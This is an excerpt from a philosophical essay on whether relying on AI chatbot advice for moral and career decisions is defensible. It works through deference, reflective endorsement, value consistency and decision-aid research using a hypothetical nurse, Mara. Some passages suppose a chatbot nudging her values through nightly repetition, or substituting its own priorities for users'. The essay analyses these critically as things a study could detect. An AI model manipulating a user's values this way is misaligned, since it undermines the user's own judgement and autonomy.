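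Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a system trained on people's moral judgments can at best reproduce what those people would have said at the time. In the datasets that recorded their demographics, these people were overwhelmingly white and American. Delphi also failed to distinguish between different kinds of "should". It answered "you shouldn't" about drinking coffee both for pregnant women, where the issue is health, and for Mormons, where it is religious observance.

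Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as describing people's moral views, but Talat and colleagues reply that issuing verdicts also tells people what to do. They consider such systems unsafe however accurate they are, because nobody can hold a machine responsible for its judgements and because its verdicts cut off the debate through which moral views develop. Whether verdicts cut off debate seems to depend on how people use them, since people could also argue with them. But Delphi's short answers gave users little to argue with, so anyone who followed them was deferring almost entirely to the system.

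Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, had already proposed a system that would let users choose their own principles. For example, someone looking for a restaurant could enter animal welfare as a criterion. The software would gather information about nearby restaurants, rank them by how well they met the criterion and recommend one. People without a worked-out moral theory could answer questions about particular cases, from which the software would infer their principles. Its advice would always be conditional on the user's principles.

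Howell calls this derivative deference, and it works best when a person's principles are clear and only the facts are missing. For example, few diners can find out how a restaurant's suppliers treat their animals. Mara, however, is mostly asking how much each of her principles matters. If she enters "keep promises" and "make good use of my abilities", the software can't tell her which should give way unless she also tells it how much each one matters.

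Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, add objections from psychology. People's moral values shift with context and experience, so an adviser may go on applying principles its user no longer holds. People are also never free of bias, so there is no moment when they can enter their "true" values. Users who only have to accept or reject recommendations may get worse at moral judgement through lack of practice.

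Giubilini and Savulescu have since accepted part of this criticism. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024), they and their colleagues describe earlier proposals, including their own, as relying on static values. They suggest training a language model on a person's writings, conversations and perhaps behaviour, so that it can infer how the person's values are changing. The system is hypothetical, and they say its feasibility is uncertain.

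Such a model might keep up with Mara better, but it could also make her deference harder to defend. She would no longer have chosen the principles herself and might not know which of them produced the advice. Howell finds derivative deference more troubling when the person is ignorant in this way. He also thinks it would be odd for someone who had forgotten their moral views to readopt one just because they used to hold it. Mara would be doing something similar if she followed a model of her past self without asking whether she still agreed with it.

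### From the promise to the job

Some of these arguments don't apply when Mara asks only whether the job would suit her. Enoch's argument rests on a duty to avoid wrongdoing. Mara is allowed to take some risks with her own career but not with her father's welfare, so here she has no duty to follow whoever is most likely to be right. Hills's point about moral worth doesn't apply either, since people don't usually need moral credit for choosing a job they will enjoy.

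Sliwa's defence applies in part to the question about the job. An experienced nurse may know much better than Mara what running a ward is like, and a friend may notice that she always talks herself out of opportunities. But while an impartial adviser helps with the question of the promise by setting Mara's interests aside, the question about the job concerns those interests, and she usually knows more about them than the adviser does.

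Sparrow says that, in theory, anyone could make a person's prudential decisions, meaning those about the person's own interests. By his account, Mara could hand over the question about the job as she would a mortgage calculation. This seems too simple, because a mortgage calculator needs only a few figures, whereas someone choosing Mara's job would need to know what she cares about, and she may still be working that out. His point about experience does apply, since a nurse who has made the same move can tell her first-hand what a chatbot can only repeat from others.

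Knutzen suspects that deference is a problem well beyond morality, in decisions such as whom to marry or whether to have chemotherapy. He thinks people should normally make such decisions themselves, even if someone else could judge better, but he offers this as a hypothesis and leaves open which values would support it. His own argument about owing others a justification gives it only limited support. Mara owes her father an explanation for breaking a promise to him, but she doesn't have to explain to anyone why she prefers hospital work to teaching.

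Hills's practical argument for understanding holds up best. If Mara knows that the post suits her because she likes training junior nurses, she can recognise a better offer later, or notice if the hospital has replaced that training with paperwork.

### When deference is defensible

A person can reasonably defer to an adviser on a moral question if they have good grounds for thinking the adviser is more likely than they are to be right about that question, and if equally credible advisers would not disagree about it. The case for deferring is stronger if the person has to act soon and a mistake could seriously wrong someone. They should still treat the decision as their own, and look for the reasons afterwards if they keep relying on the belief.

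A friend who knows both Mara and her father could meet these conditions the night before the hospital's deadline. This would be harder for a chatbot, mostly because it has only Mara's account. It could meet them more easily on a narrower question, such as whether her draft message to her father is unkind, because she can show it everything relevant.

On the question about the job, a reliable adviser would have to be good at predicting what suits Mara. She could reasonably follow such an adviser when little is at stake or she has no time to think, but she has no duty to.

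Even a perfectly reliable verdict would leave Mara poorly prepared for a change in circumstances. Suppose the chatbot rightly tells her that she may leave, and three months later the carer her father chose resigns and an agency starts sending someone different each day. If Mara understood that she was free to leave only because he would be with someone he knew, she will see at once that she has to do something. If she has only the verdict, she could ask the chatbot again, but she may not realise that she needs to.

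A chatbot can help with this by giving its reasons. Sliwa argues that people can learn from testimony both that an action is wrong and why, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* defends a similar view of cooperative, rather than merely deferential, testimony. But Mara could accept the chatbot's reasons on trust, just as she accepted its verdict. On Hills's account, she understands them only if she can use them herself, for instance to work out how the carer's resignation affects her promise.

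## Whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection

Mara might be glad she listened to the chatbot even if she never works through its reasons herself. If she knew the relevant facts, thought it over calmly and approved of having let the chatbot change her mind, an outsider would find it hard to insist that she had relied on it badly. The standard of reflective endorsement is based on this idea.

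Anthropic applies a version of this standard to its own chatbot. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The case would be different if they had said they wanted to improve their own abilities, or if Claude could reasonably infer that depending on it was against their interest. When a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the user having other good sources of support.

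That wording dates from January 2026. The clause may change, since Anthropic calls the constitution a living document and says it will keep an up-to-date version on its website. The company also warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of what the document describes.

The programmer is an easy case, because they know what they are giving up and can run the code to see if it works. Mara has no similar way to test her decision. She may also not know what she handed over, since the chatbot could have changed how she sees her duty to her father as well as which option she chose.

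### Where the standard comes from

The idea of endorsement comes from work on free will. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) notes that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move you to act. Frankfurt imagines an addict who craves a drug but also wants to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. If he takes the drug anyway, this unwilling addict can say that the craving moved him against his will. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. A third is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that this willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't stop if he wanted to.

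People can relate to advice in the same ways that Harry Frankfurt's unwilling, wanton and willing addicts relate to their drug. One person keeps doing what a chatbot recommends and wishes they didn't, another follows it without thinking about whether they want to, and a third is glad to follow it. Endorsement is an easy standard to meet. Like the willing addict, someone who could no longer choose a birthday present without asking a chatbot would meet it if they were delighted with the arrangement.

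Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, applies the idea to influences, which brings it closer to advice. He holds that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and have come to do so in a way that meets certain conditions. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes a later version, which requires that nothing has influenced the identification so as to make it "in some way alien to the individual". She argues that some people could meet these conditions and still not be autonomous. Dworkin accepted that a person could autonomously choose to live at someone else's command.

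Frankfurt doesn't require people to be well informed when they form second-order volitions, and he says they may do so capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. The demand for *informed* reflection comes from ideal-adviser theories of what is good for a person. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his condition would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and for Railton this is what makes clear fluids good for him.

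Reflective endorsement takes the idea of approval from Frankfurt and Dworkin and the idea of information from Railton. The combination needs adjusting to judge reliance. A fully informed Mara would know the date of her father's death, so she would judge her reliance by how things turned out, and the problem of the two identical loans would return. "Informed" should instead mean that she knows whatever she could have found out when she decided.

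### Endorsing a decision, the advice or the habit

Mara could endorse her decision without endorsing her reliance on the chatbot, or the reverse. Suppose she is glad she went abroad, but rereads the conversation and notices that the chatbot recommended going without asking anything about her father. She endorses the decision but thinks she was foolish to base it on that advice. If the job turns out to be miserable instead, she might still think that the chatbot's argument was good and that she was right to give it weight.

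The standard is whether the person, on reflection, approves of how much she let the advice change her decision. A researcher who asks only "Are you happy with your choice?" will instead measure whether she is pleased with the decision, which is a separate matter.

A person may endorse each use of AI advice and still regret the habit, so the habit needs to be considered separately. Mara may stand by her use of the chatbot over the job, then realise months later that she has since consulted it about every quarrel with her sister. She might think each of these conversations was harmless and still dislike having become someone who can't start a difficult phone call without one. Similarly, the programmer in Anthropic's example may be fine with not learning to write one script, but after two hundred scripts they may regret that they never learned to program.

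Whether a person endorses a habit is in one way easier to assess than whether they endorse a single decision, because they have many instances to look back on and can still change course. But the problem of the willing addict is also most serious for habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes philosophers who think that governing oneself requires some self-respect and self-trust, which other people can undermine. If months of asking had worn away Mara's confidence in her own judgement, she might approve of the habit because she no longer believed she could manage without it.

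### How the verdict on Mara changes

To apply the standard, somebody has to decide when Mara reflects and what she knows at the time. What she knows matters especially with chatbots, because the same chatbot can answer the same message differently on another occasion. Suppose that on a second run the chatbot would have advised Mara to stay, on the grounds that other jobs will come up and her father has little time left. Her view of her own reliance might then vary as follows.

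| When she reflects | What she knows | Her likely view of having relied on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The same evening | Only the answer she received | Approves, because the point about paying for care seems decisive |
| The same evening | That a second run advised staying | Disapproves, and wants to compare the two arguments |
| Just after signing the contract | Only the answer she received | Approves, with some relief that the matter is closed |
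| Six months later | That her father is doing well | Approves |
| Six months later | That her father died in the second month | Disapproves |
| Six months later | That her father is doing well and a second run advised staying | Glad she went, uneasy about how she decided |

Her conduct is the same in every row. Someone who wanted to defend the chatbot could pick the first row, and a critic could pick the second or the fifth.

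Some of these choices are better than others, though. Her father's death is no evidence about whether Mara should have listened to the chatbot, because nobody could have foreseen it. The second run is strong evidence, because she could have discovered its result herself in a minute and it bears directly on how much weight a recommendation from this source deserved. It doesn't change the strength of the argument about paying for care. But if Mara was persuaded partly because she thought a well-informed adviser had considered her case and favored one side, she now knows that it might as easily have favored the other.

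Deciding when to ask Mara is harder. If she reflects the same evening, she can still change her mind, but she is tired and has only imagined the move. In six months she will know what the move is like, but she will also have a strong interest in believing that she chose well. A reasonable compromise is to ask her after a few days, before she commits, and again later, and to try to explain any large difference between her answers rather than average them, which would hide it.

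It also matters who judges whether a person would endorse the reliance. The clause in the constitution concerns what the person *would* endorse, and Claude has to act on it before the person has reflected. Claude therefore judges first, and must predict Mara's considered view from a few paragraphs she typed. A friend could predict it better. An ideally informed Mara would be the best judge, but she is hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that philosophers disagree about a similar point, whether an autonomous person must actually endorse their motives or whether it is enough that they would under suitable conditions. For checking on a chatbot, only the actual Mara, given the relevant facts, can provide a verdict that anyone can record.

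### Whether reflection has any special authority

If Mara approves of having relied on the chatbot, we can still ask whether she approves of the attitude behind that approval. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects to Frankfurt that second-order volitions are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict adds contenders without giving any of them special authority. Frankfurt had already replied that the series of approvals ends when a person commits decisively to one desire, because no further question then remains for them. Watson thinks this is arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed instead to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness about the motive or resistance to it.

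Watson's own answer is that people's values express their own point of view. By values he means the principles and aims that people would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making up a good and defensible life. People can step back from some of their values, but only by relying on other values. He also thinks people usually start by asking which course of action is more worth taking, rather than which of their desires should move them to act. Sarah Buss objects that all theories based on endorsement face a vicious regress. *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) defends Watson's version against her objection.

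The regress is less of a problem in practice than in theory, because Mara can stop when more thought no longer changes her answer. But a stable answer can still be bad, and the chatbot may have made it stable.

### Approval that the advice itself produced

Suppose Mara talks to the chatbot every night for a month. It tells her repeatedly that she has always sacrificed herself for others and that maturity means putting her own life first. She comes to believe this, takes the post, and later approves of having listened because the chatbot taught her to put herself first. Her approval is sincere, but it comes from the influence she is supposed to be assessing.

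According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the strictest theories of endorsement treat the origin of a person's attitudes as irrelevant. Frankfurt accepts this even if someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He says both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. Frankfurt may be right about responsibility, and Mara may well be responsible for leaving her father, but it doesn't follow that she relied on the chatbot well. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination can produce those desires too.

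But an influence isn't bad just because it changes the standards by which a person later judges it. Education does this, and so does most good advice about how to live. An old friend might have told Mara the same thing about sacrificing herself, and she might have been right to be grateful. The objection therefore shows that some approval is worthless as evidence, but it doesn't show which.

People also tend to like an option more once they have chosen it. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. On average, they rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that some of this change would appear even if choosing had no effect, because a choice reveals preferences that a rough first rating misses. Later experiments that allowed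 for this still found an effect, so Mara's contentment after six months is weak evidence. It would help to ask her before she signs the contract, and to ask about the reliance separately from the choice, since she can admit that she decided carelessly without having to conclude that she is living in the wrong country.

### Preferences that adapt, and choices that change the chooser

A person's preferences can also shift, without the person noticing, to fit what is available, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster calls such preferences adaptive and distinguishes them from deliberate attempts to want what one can have.

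This worry applies more to the habit of asking than to a single decision. Someone with no close friends nearby may say that they prefer a chatbot because it is patient and never gossips. That may be true, or they may have stopped wanting a kind of company that they can't get. One way to find out is to offer them other options, such as regular conversations with a good counsellor, and see whether they still turn to the chatbot first.

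An adapted preference can still be sensible. If Mara has nobody else to ask before the hospital's deadline, she may be right to use the chatbot and right to approve of that choice later. Her approval is then good evidence that she did well with the options she had. But a company or health service thinking of replacing counsellors with software would want to know whether those options were good enough, and her approval is poor evidence of that.

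L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different problem. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned from any description, and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. Moving abroad could be like this for Mara. She can't fully grasp beforehand what it would be like to hear about her father's bad nights over the phone, and once abroad she may care more about her career and less about being near home. So she might sincerely disapprove of the chatbot's influence before the move and sincerely approve of it afterwards, and it isn't obvious which judgement should take precedence.

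The later Mara's judgment may not settle the matter, even though she has tried both lives. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2009 against reasoning of the form "I'll be glad I did it", because people become attached to the particular lives they end up with. Someone who had a child very young may be wholeheartedly glad of that child even if they would have done better to wait. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life, and the new preferences, would be like. A chatbot can't answer that for Mara, but it could point out that this is part of what she is deciding.

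Paul's problem affects whether people would endorse a decision more than whether they would endorse relying on AI advice to make it. Both before and after the move, Mara can see that the chatbot never asked about her father, or that she never checked whether it would give the same answer twice, even if her new ambitions make her more forgiving of these omissions.

### Conditions on how the approval came about

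The main reply to these objections is to add a condition about the history of a person's desires. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts theories based on the structure of those desires, such as Frankfurt's, with theories based on the process that formed them, and places Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele in the second group.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman argues that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had. Their lack of resistance must also not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

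A researcher could apply this to Mara's month of nightly conversations by showing her the transcripts, so that she can see how her belief about self-sacrifice developed. Suppose she notices that the chatbot first mentioned self-sacrifice after she complained about a tiring weekend, then repeated it whenever she sounded unsure. Her later approval doesn't count if she thinks "I would have told it to stop if I had seen this", but it still counts if she thinks the comments, though repetitive, contained something true about her.

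In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele argues that people's autonomy depends partly on how they acquired their values, using the example of two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, and her dean wants her to be more productive. He hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values while she sleeps. Beth now endorses her long hours as wholeheartedly as Ann does. If only present attitudes mattered, the two would be equally autonomous, and Mele thinks they clearly aren't. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values that she can't practically shed. Mele also thinks autonomous people must deliberate reliably and have beliefs that let them do so in an informed way.

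Mele's ban on bypassing would rule out very little of what chatbots do. A chatbot that gives Mara an argument engages her reasoning, and she can disagree, end the conversation or change her mind later. His requirement about beliefs would rule out more, since a chatbot that invented a visa rule would violate it. Flattery and the selective use of true facts fall between these two cases. Christman's test is better suited to them because people often object to such methods once they notice them.

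Christman asks what Mara would have resisted, but she has to answer with the standards she has now. If the chatbot changed those standards, she may see nothing to resist. Christman excludes approval that results from influences that inhibit reflection, but somebody still has to identify those influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls theories incomplete if they stipulate that certain influences interfere with a person's reasoning without explaining why those and not others.

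Historical conditions also miss the problem with the second run. Suppose the chatbot gave Mara an honest argument for going, and she examined it and found it convincing. Nothing bypassed her judgement, and she would have had no reason to resist. Yet a different run would have given her an equally honest argument for staying, and she might have found that convincing too. Her actual history meets the conditions, but the outcome depended on chance. Christman and Mele were concerned with deliberate manipulation, and their conditions were never meant to detect the role of chance. Telling Mara about the other answer addresses it more directly than any condition on her history.

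### How a study could measure endorsement

A researcher could recruit people who are torn between two options and about to ask a chatbot. Before asking, each person would record which way they lean, how strongly, and how much they want a recommendation to count. The researcher would then send each person's message to the chatbot several times, show the person one answer chosen at random, and keep the rest. Because the chatbot's answers vary, the researcher could compare people who received opposite recommendations without inventing any advice.

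A few days later, while participants could still change their decisions, the researcher would tell a random half of them what the other answers recommended. The researcher would then ask all participants whether they approved of their decision, of letting the advice affect it, and of asking a chatbot about such decisions in general, and would ask again several months later.

In an example with invented numbers, 120 of 200 participants might follow the chatbot's recommendation. Among the 60 who hear nothing about the other answers, 48 (80%) approve of having relied on the chatbot. Among the 60 who learn that other runs advised the opposite, 27 (45%) approve. Most participants in both groups approve of the decision itself, 50 in the first and 47 in the second. The gap of 35 percentage points in approval of reliance would suggest that much of that approval depended on not knowing how much the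 advice varied.

The wording of the questions would matter. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that philosophers have conflated two distinct forms of endorsement. Some theories treat endorsement as wanting to have a motive, others as taking it to be a reason, and others as not feeling alienated from it. Mara may judge that she had good reason to follow the advice and still feel that the decision isn't quite hers, so the researcher should ask about both.

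Participants also can't reliably say how much the advice influenced them. Wakeman, in *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, draws on psychological research suggesting that people lack introspective access to their own mental processes, and people may form many preferences only while they are choosing. It is therefore better to measure influence by comparing participants who received opposite recommendations. Participants would be asked only whether they approve, and they would see their original statement and the full conversation so that they don't have to rely on memory.

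### What regret shows

Some users have told chatbots that they regret acting on their advice. Such regret is sometimes evidence of bad reliance, but it can also follow a decision that nobody should criticise. Bernard Williams's essay *Moral Luck* describes a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. He will feel terrible in a way that a bystander will not, and we would think less of him if he didn't. If Mara's father dies while she is abroad, she may feel something similar even if she decided as well as anyone could.

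Guilt can also come from upbringing. Watson mentions people raised to believe that divorce is always wrong, who still feel averse to it although they no longer see any reason to stay married. Mara may feel guilty because her family taught her that daughters don't leave, even though she thinks on reflection that she was free to go.

Lack of regret proves just as little, because people readily come to like what they have chosen. A researcher learns most from what the regret is about. If Mara says, "I wish I had asked my father before I asked the chatbot," she identifies something she could have done differently on the night she decided. She could say this even if he were alive and well and she loved the job. The researcher would learn nothing about the chatbot from "I wish he had lived longer."

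## Whether the decision fits the person's own values

Under the standard of value consistency, Mara's reliance on the chatbot was appropriate if the resulting decision fits the values she held before she asked. Her approval after the event is hard to interpret, because the advice and the decision may both have changed how she judges them. A researcher can avoid part of this problem by comparing the decision with her earlier values.

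To apply it, the researcher needs a list of Mara's values, the weight she gives each, and a way to score how well each option serves them. The list should include lasting values but not passing preferences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, count value judgements that are inauthentic to a person's values as a form of disempowerment. Following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, they define values as guiding principles that hold across situations. Mara's concern for her family has shaped her decisions for years, so it belongs on the list. Her longing to get away after a week of night shifts doesn't, even if it is her strongest feeling as she types.

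Valuing something also takes more than believing it is good. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, adopts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing has four parts: believing the thing is good, being emotionally sensitive to it, seeing it as a source of reasons to act, and feeling that these responses are warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable but doesn't value it herself, and people who know her would be baffled if she travelled to Germany to hear it. If a questionnaire asked Mara only whether careers are important, someone reading her answer could mistake this kind of belief for a value.

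### Mara's decision in numbers

Suppose that before the conversation Mara weights family at 50%, work at 30% and money at 20%, and that she had these weights before anyone asked about them. She scores each option out of ten on each value. After the conversation her scores are the same, but she now weights family at 30% and work at 50%.

| Option | Family | Work | Money | Total with earlier weights | Total with later weights |
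|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going | 2 | 9 | 8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Staying | 9 | 5 | 5 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

The first total for going is (0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × 9) + (0.2 × 8), or 5.3. Mara takes the post, a decision that fails by her earlier weights but passes by her later ones. Value consistency is based on the values she already held, so by that standard she relied on the chatbot badly.

If the weight on money stays at 20%, going scores higher than staying once the weight on family drops below about 35%, which can happen while she still cares about her father. So a researcher whose estimate of her weights could be off by 15 or 20 points can't be sure which option scores higher.

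The chatbot could also have changed Mara's decision without changing her weights. If she accepted its argument about paying for a carer and raised the family score for going from 2 to 6, going would total 7.3 and win under her earlier weights. Her decision would pass, because she would have changed her mind about an option but not her priorities. The researcher should therefore record scores and weights separately, before and after the conversation. The new score could still be wrong, for instance if no good carer is available near her father's home.

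### Catching an adviser that uses its own priorities

A colleague in Mara's position can reach a different decision under value consistency. If the colleague scores the options as Mara does but gives work 60% of the weight and family and money 20% each, going has the higher total, 7.4 to 5.8.

Researchers can also use this standard to detect an adviser that substitutes its own priorities for the user's. They could record the weights several hundred people give their values, have each person describe an offer like Mara's to a chatbot, and check whether the recommendations vary with the weights. If the chatbot tells nearly everyone to go, its advice reflects something other than what these people care about. Sharma and colleagues think that an AI which replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions. They object to deference only when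 it leads people away from their values or from an accurate view of their situation.

A decision can meet this standard by luck, though. If only one of two options fits, someone who tosses a coin will choose it half the time. One decision is therefore weak evidence of whether a person relied on advice well. It would be more informative to compare people who have the chatbot's advice with people who don't, and see how often each group's decisions fit their earlier weights.

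### How medical researchers measure the fit

Medical researchers have tried for more than twenty years to measure whether treatment decisions fit patients' values, because the best treatment often depends on those values. Much of their work concerns decision aids, which describe each option's benefits and harms and help patients work out what they care about.

*Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) reviews the measures of informed choice in use. One of the most common, the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, combines eight knowledge questions, four ratings of the person's attitude to a screening test, and a record of whether they took it. A choice counts as informed if the person knew enough and acted in line with their attitude. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* applied the same rule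 to breast screening, so a well-informed woman who disliked the idea of screening and did not attend counted as having made an informed choice.

The rule depends heavily on its cut-offs. In the version that Sprosen and colleagues describe, an attitude score above 22 counts as positive. Two women could both answer six knowledge questions correctly and take the test, with attitude scores of 22 and 23, and only the woman who scored 23 would count as having made an informed choice.

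A more serious problem for judging advice is that an attitude to a test is not a lasting value. The equivalent for Mara would be to ask her after the conversation how good an idea the move is, and then see whether she moves. Her decision would almost certainly match her answer, even if the chatbot had given her that attitude an hour earlier.

Decision aids seem to improve fit as researchers measure it. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) pooled 21 studies with 9,377 participants and found that people who used an aid were about 1.75 times as likely as those receiving usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. But this outcome includes being informed, and the aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100, so some of the improvement may have come from people learning more about their options.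 The aids made no difference to how much people regretted their decisions.

*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of exercises that ask people what matters to them. Across the 11 trials that counted decisions at odds with people's stated values, the exercises reduced such decisions by 4 percentage points, or one fewer for every 25 people. The best results came from multicriteria decision analysis, which works much like the table above. People rate how much each consideration matters, and a model calculates how well each option fits.

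Witteman and colleagues warn that this advantage may be partly circular, because the exercise shows people which option matches their ratings and the researchers then count how many chose that option. Hypothetical decisions also heavily influenced the main findings. In several of the experiments, for example, healthy adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations.

People may not notice when their choices fit their values better. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found that a values clarification exercise improved this fit but did not make people feel clearer about their values or less conflicted about the decision. Asking Mara whether she feels she followed her values is therefore a poor substitute for recording them beforehand.

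Few researchers measure whether decisions fit people's values. Sprosen and colleagues cite a review of 86 trials in which 60 measured knowledge and only 13 measured whether choices matched values, and they find no consensus on how to measure that match. Researchers studying chatbots would be borrowing these unsettled methods for a harder task, because Mara's decision, unlike a typical screening decision, doesn't have a short list of known consequences.

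### Bad values and firm limits

Suppose Mara's brother gives money 90% of the weight in his decisions and family 10%. He asks a chatbot whether to put their father in the cheapest care home, and it tells him to go ahead. The decision fits his values, but advice that made him hesitate would have been better. People can also hold values that serve them badly. For example, someone might pursue prestige because their parents did and get little from it.

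It seems right to apply the standard only to morally permissible options, but somebody then has to decide which options those are. Value consistency works fairly well for judging whether the job would suit Mara, but it can't settle whether she may break her promise, because her obligations to her father don't shrink when she cares about them less.

People's values also conflict. Schwartz (2022) says that people everywhere feel torn between openness to change and conservation, and between pursuing their own success and looking after others. Mara's offer involves both conflicts. Adding up weighted scores is one way to settle them, but it lets a high score on one value make up for a low score on another. Mara may not accept that trade-off when it comes to her father's care. If she rules out any option that scores below 3 on family, the move fails even with her later weights. A researcher who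 recorded her weights but not this limit would conclude that the move suited her.

### Options on a par

Sometimes a person's values may not rank the options. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) discusses choices, such as between a career in law and one in philosophy, where each option is better in some ways and neither seems better overall. Chang argues that the options in such a choice need not be equally good. Suppose Mara finds neither going nor staying better, and the hospital then raises its offer by a few hundred euros a year. If the two options had been equally good, this small improvement would make going better than staying. But Mara may reasonably find that going still isn't better, in which case the options were never equal.

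Chang concludes that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are very different in kind but similar in overall value, and the difference between them favours neither. A weighted sum can't represent this because either one total is higher or the two are equal, and when they are equal, even a slight increase in one score breaks the tie.

Perhaps Mara doesn't know enough about the two lives to rank them. Chang answers with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. Someone who has tasted both is the authority on which tastes better to them, and may still find that neither does, even after whipped cream improves the pie. Another explanation is that Mara's weights are vague. If the weight on family lies somewhere between 25% and 45%, going is better at one end of the range and staying is better at the other. Chang objects that vagueness would make it reasonable to settle the matter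 arbitrarily, whereas choosing a career by flipping a coin would be irrational. People who see nothing wrong with flipping a coin will find this less convincing. On either explanation, a chatbot that names a clear winner gives Mara a ranking that her values don't support.

In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that forcing a ranking on the options in a hard choice distorts their value. Goodman (2021) argues that hard choices set a firm limit on AI, which cannot and should not resolve them. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang is more optimistic about machines that help people choose careers or decide whether to marry. She thinks designers should build them to recognise hard choices and leave those to a person.

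According to Chang, someone whose options are on a par can either commit to one or drift into it. They commit by putting themselves behind something the option offers, which gives them a new reason to choose it. They drift if they take an option because it is the easiest or will please their parents. Both are rational, but only commitment makes them someone who stands for what they chose. If going and staying were on a par and Mara went because the chatbot told her to, she drifted. Checking for value consistency wouldn't reveal this, since either option would have fitted her values.

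Commitment also complicates the comparison of weights. If the options were on a par, Mara may later give work more weight because of a commitment she made rather than pressure from the chatbot. But if her first numbers were accurate, staying was clearly better, and commitment can't explain the change. On Chang's account, a commitment can create reasons only when a person's other reasons don't settle the choice.

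### When people set out to change their values

Some changes in what people care about serve values they already have. Callard gave up vegetarianism after visiting relatives in Hungary, because refusing the meat they cooked conflicted with her commitment to being a good guest. She calls this self-cultivation, and it is easy to explain in terms of value consistency.

Callard uses the word *aspiration* for working towards a value one doesn't yet fully have. As a student, she entered a doctoral programme in classics with only a vague sense of what was good about that life. She translated thousands of pages and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin, and she gradually saw the value of the work more clearly. Her earlier values didn't call for any of this. In *Proleptic Reasons*, she argues that we can't analyse learning to value something new as satisfying the values we already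 have. A friend who judged her plans only by her existing priorities might have advised her against them.

Mara's two columns of totals raise again the question of whether her earlier or later self should judge the move. Callard reports the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's view that any answer is arbitrary, and value consistency always favours the earlier person. Callard herself thinks people can change their values rationally, because someone who aspires to a new value already has some grasp of it and knows that this grasp is incomplete.

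Callard counts a change as a person's own work if they make it in response to what they see as reasons for being that way. Suppose the chatbot asks Mara why she has never applied to run a ward. She spends a month shadowing a ward manager, finds that she loves training junior staff, and comes to give work 50% of the weight. Or suppose the chatbot keeps telling her that ambition is healthy, and she ends up with the same weights but can't say why. Her decision to go fails on value consistency in both cases, though only the second looks like a failure.

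A single evening's conversation is unlikely to complete a change in what Mara values. If she rates work higher an hour later, she may only believe that it matters more, without yet having the feelings and motives that valuing it involves. Asking her again after a few weeks would help show whether the change has lasted.

Advisers can help with aspiration without taking it over. Callard says aspirants look for mentors because they can't grasp a new value alone, but don't want the mentor to grasp it for them. Her best teacher would listen closely and often reply only "Another sentence", and Callard would find she had more to say. A chatbot could similarly ask Mara what she hopes running a ward would be like, then ask her to go on.

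## Evidence that preferences are formed while choosing

Value consistency compares Mara's decision with the values she held before she asked the chatbot. This works only if those values were detailed enough to favour going or staying. Psychologists have found many cases in which people seem to have had no preference that specific until somebody asked. They call a preference *constructed* if the person formed it while hearing or answering the question.

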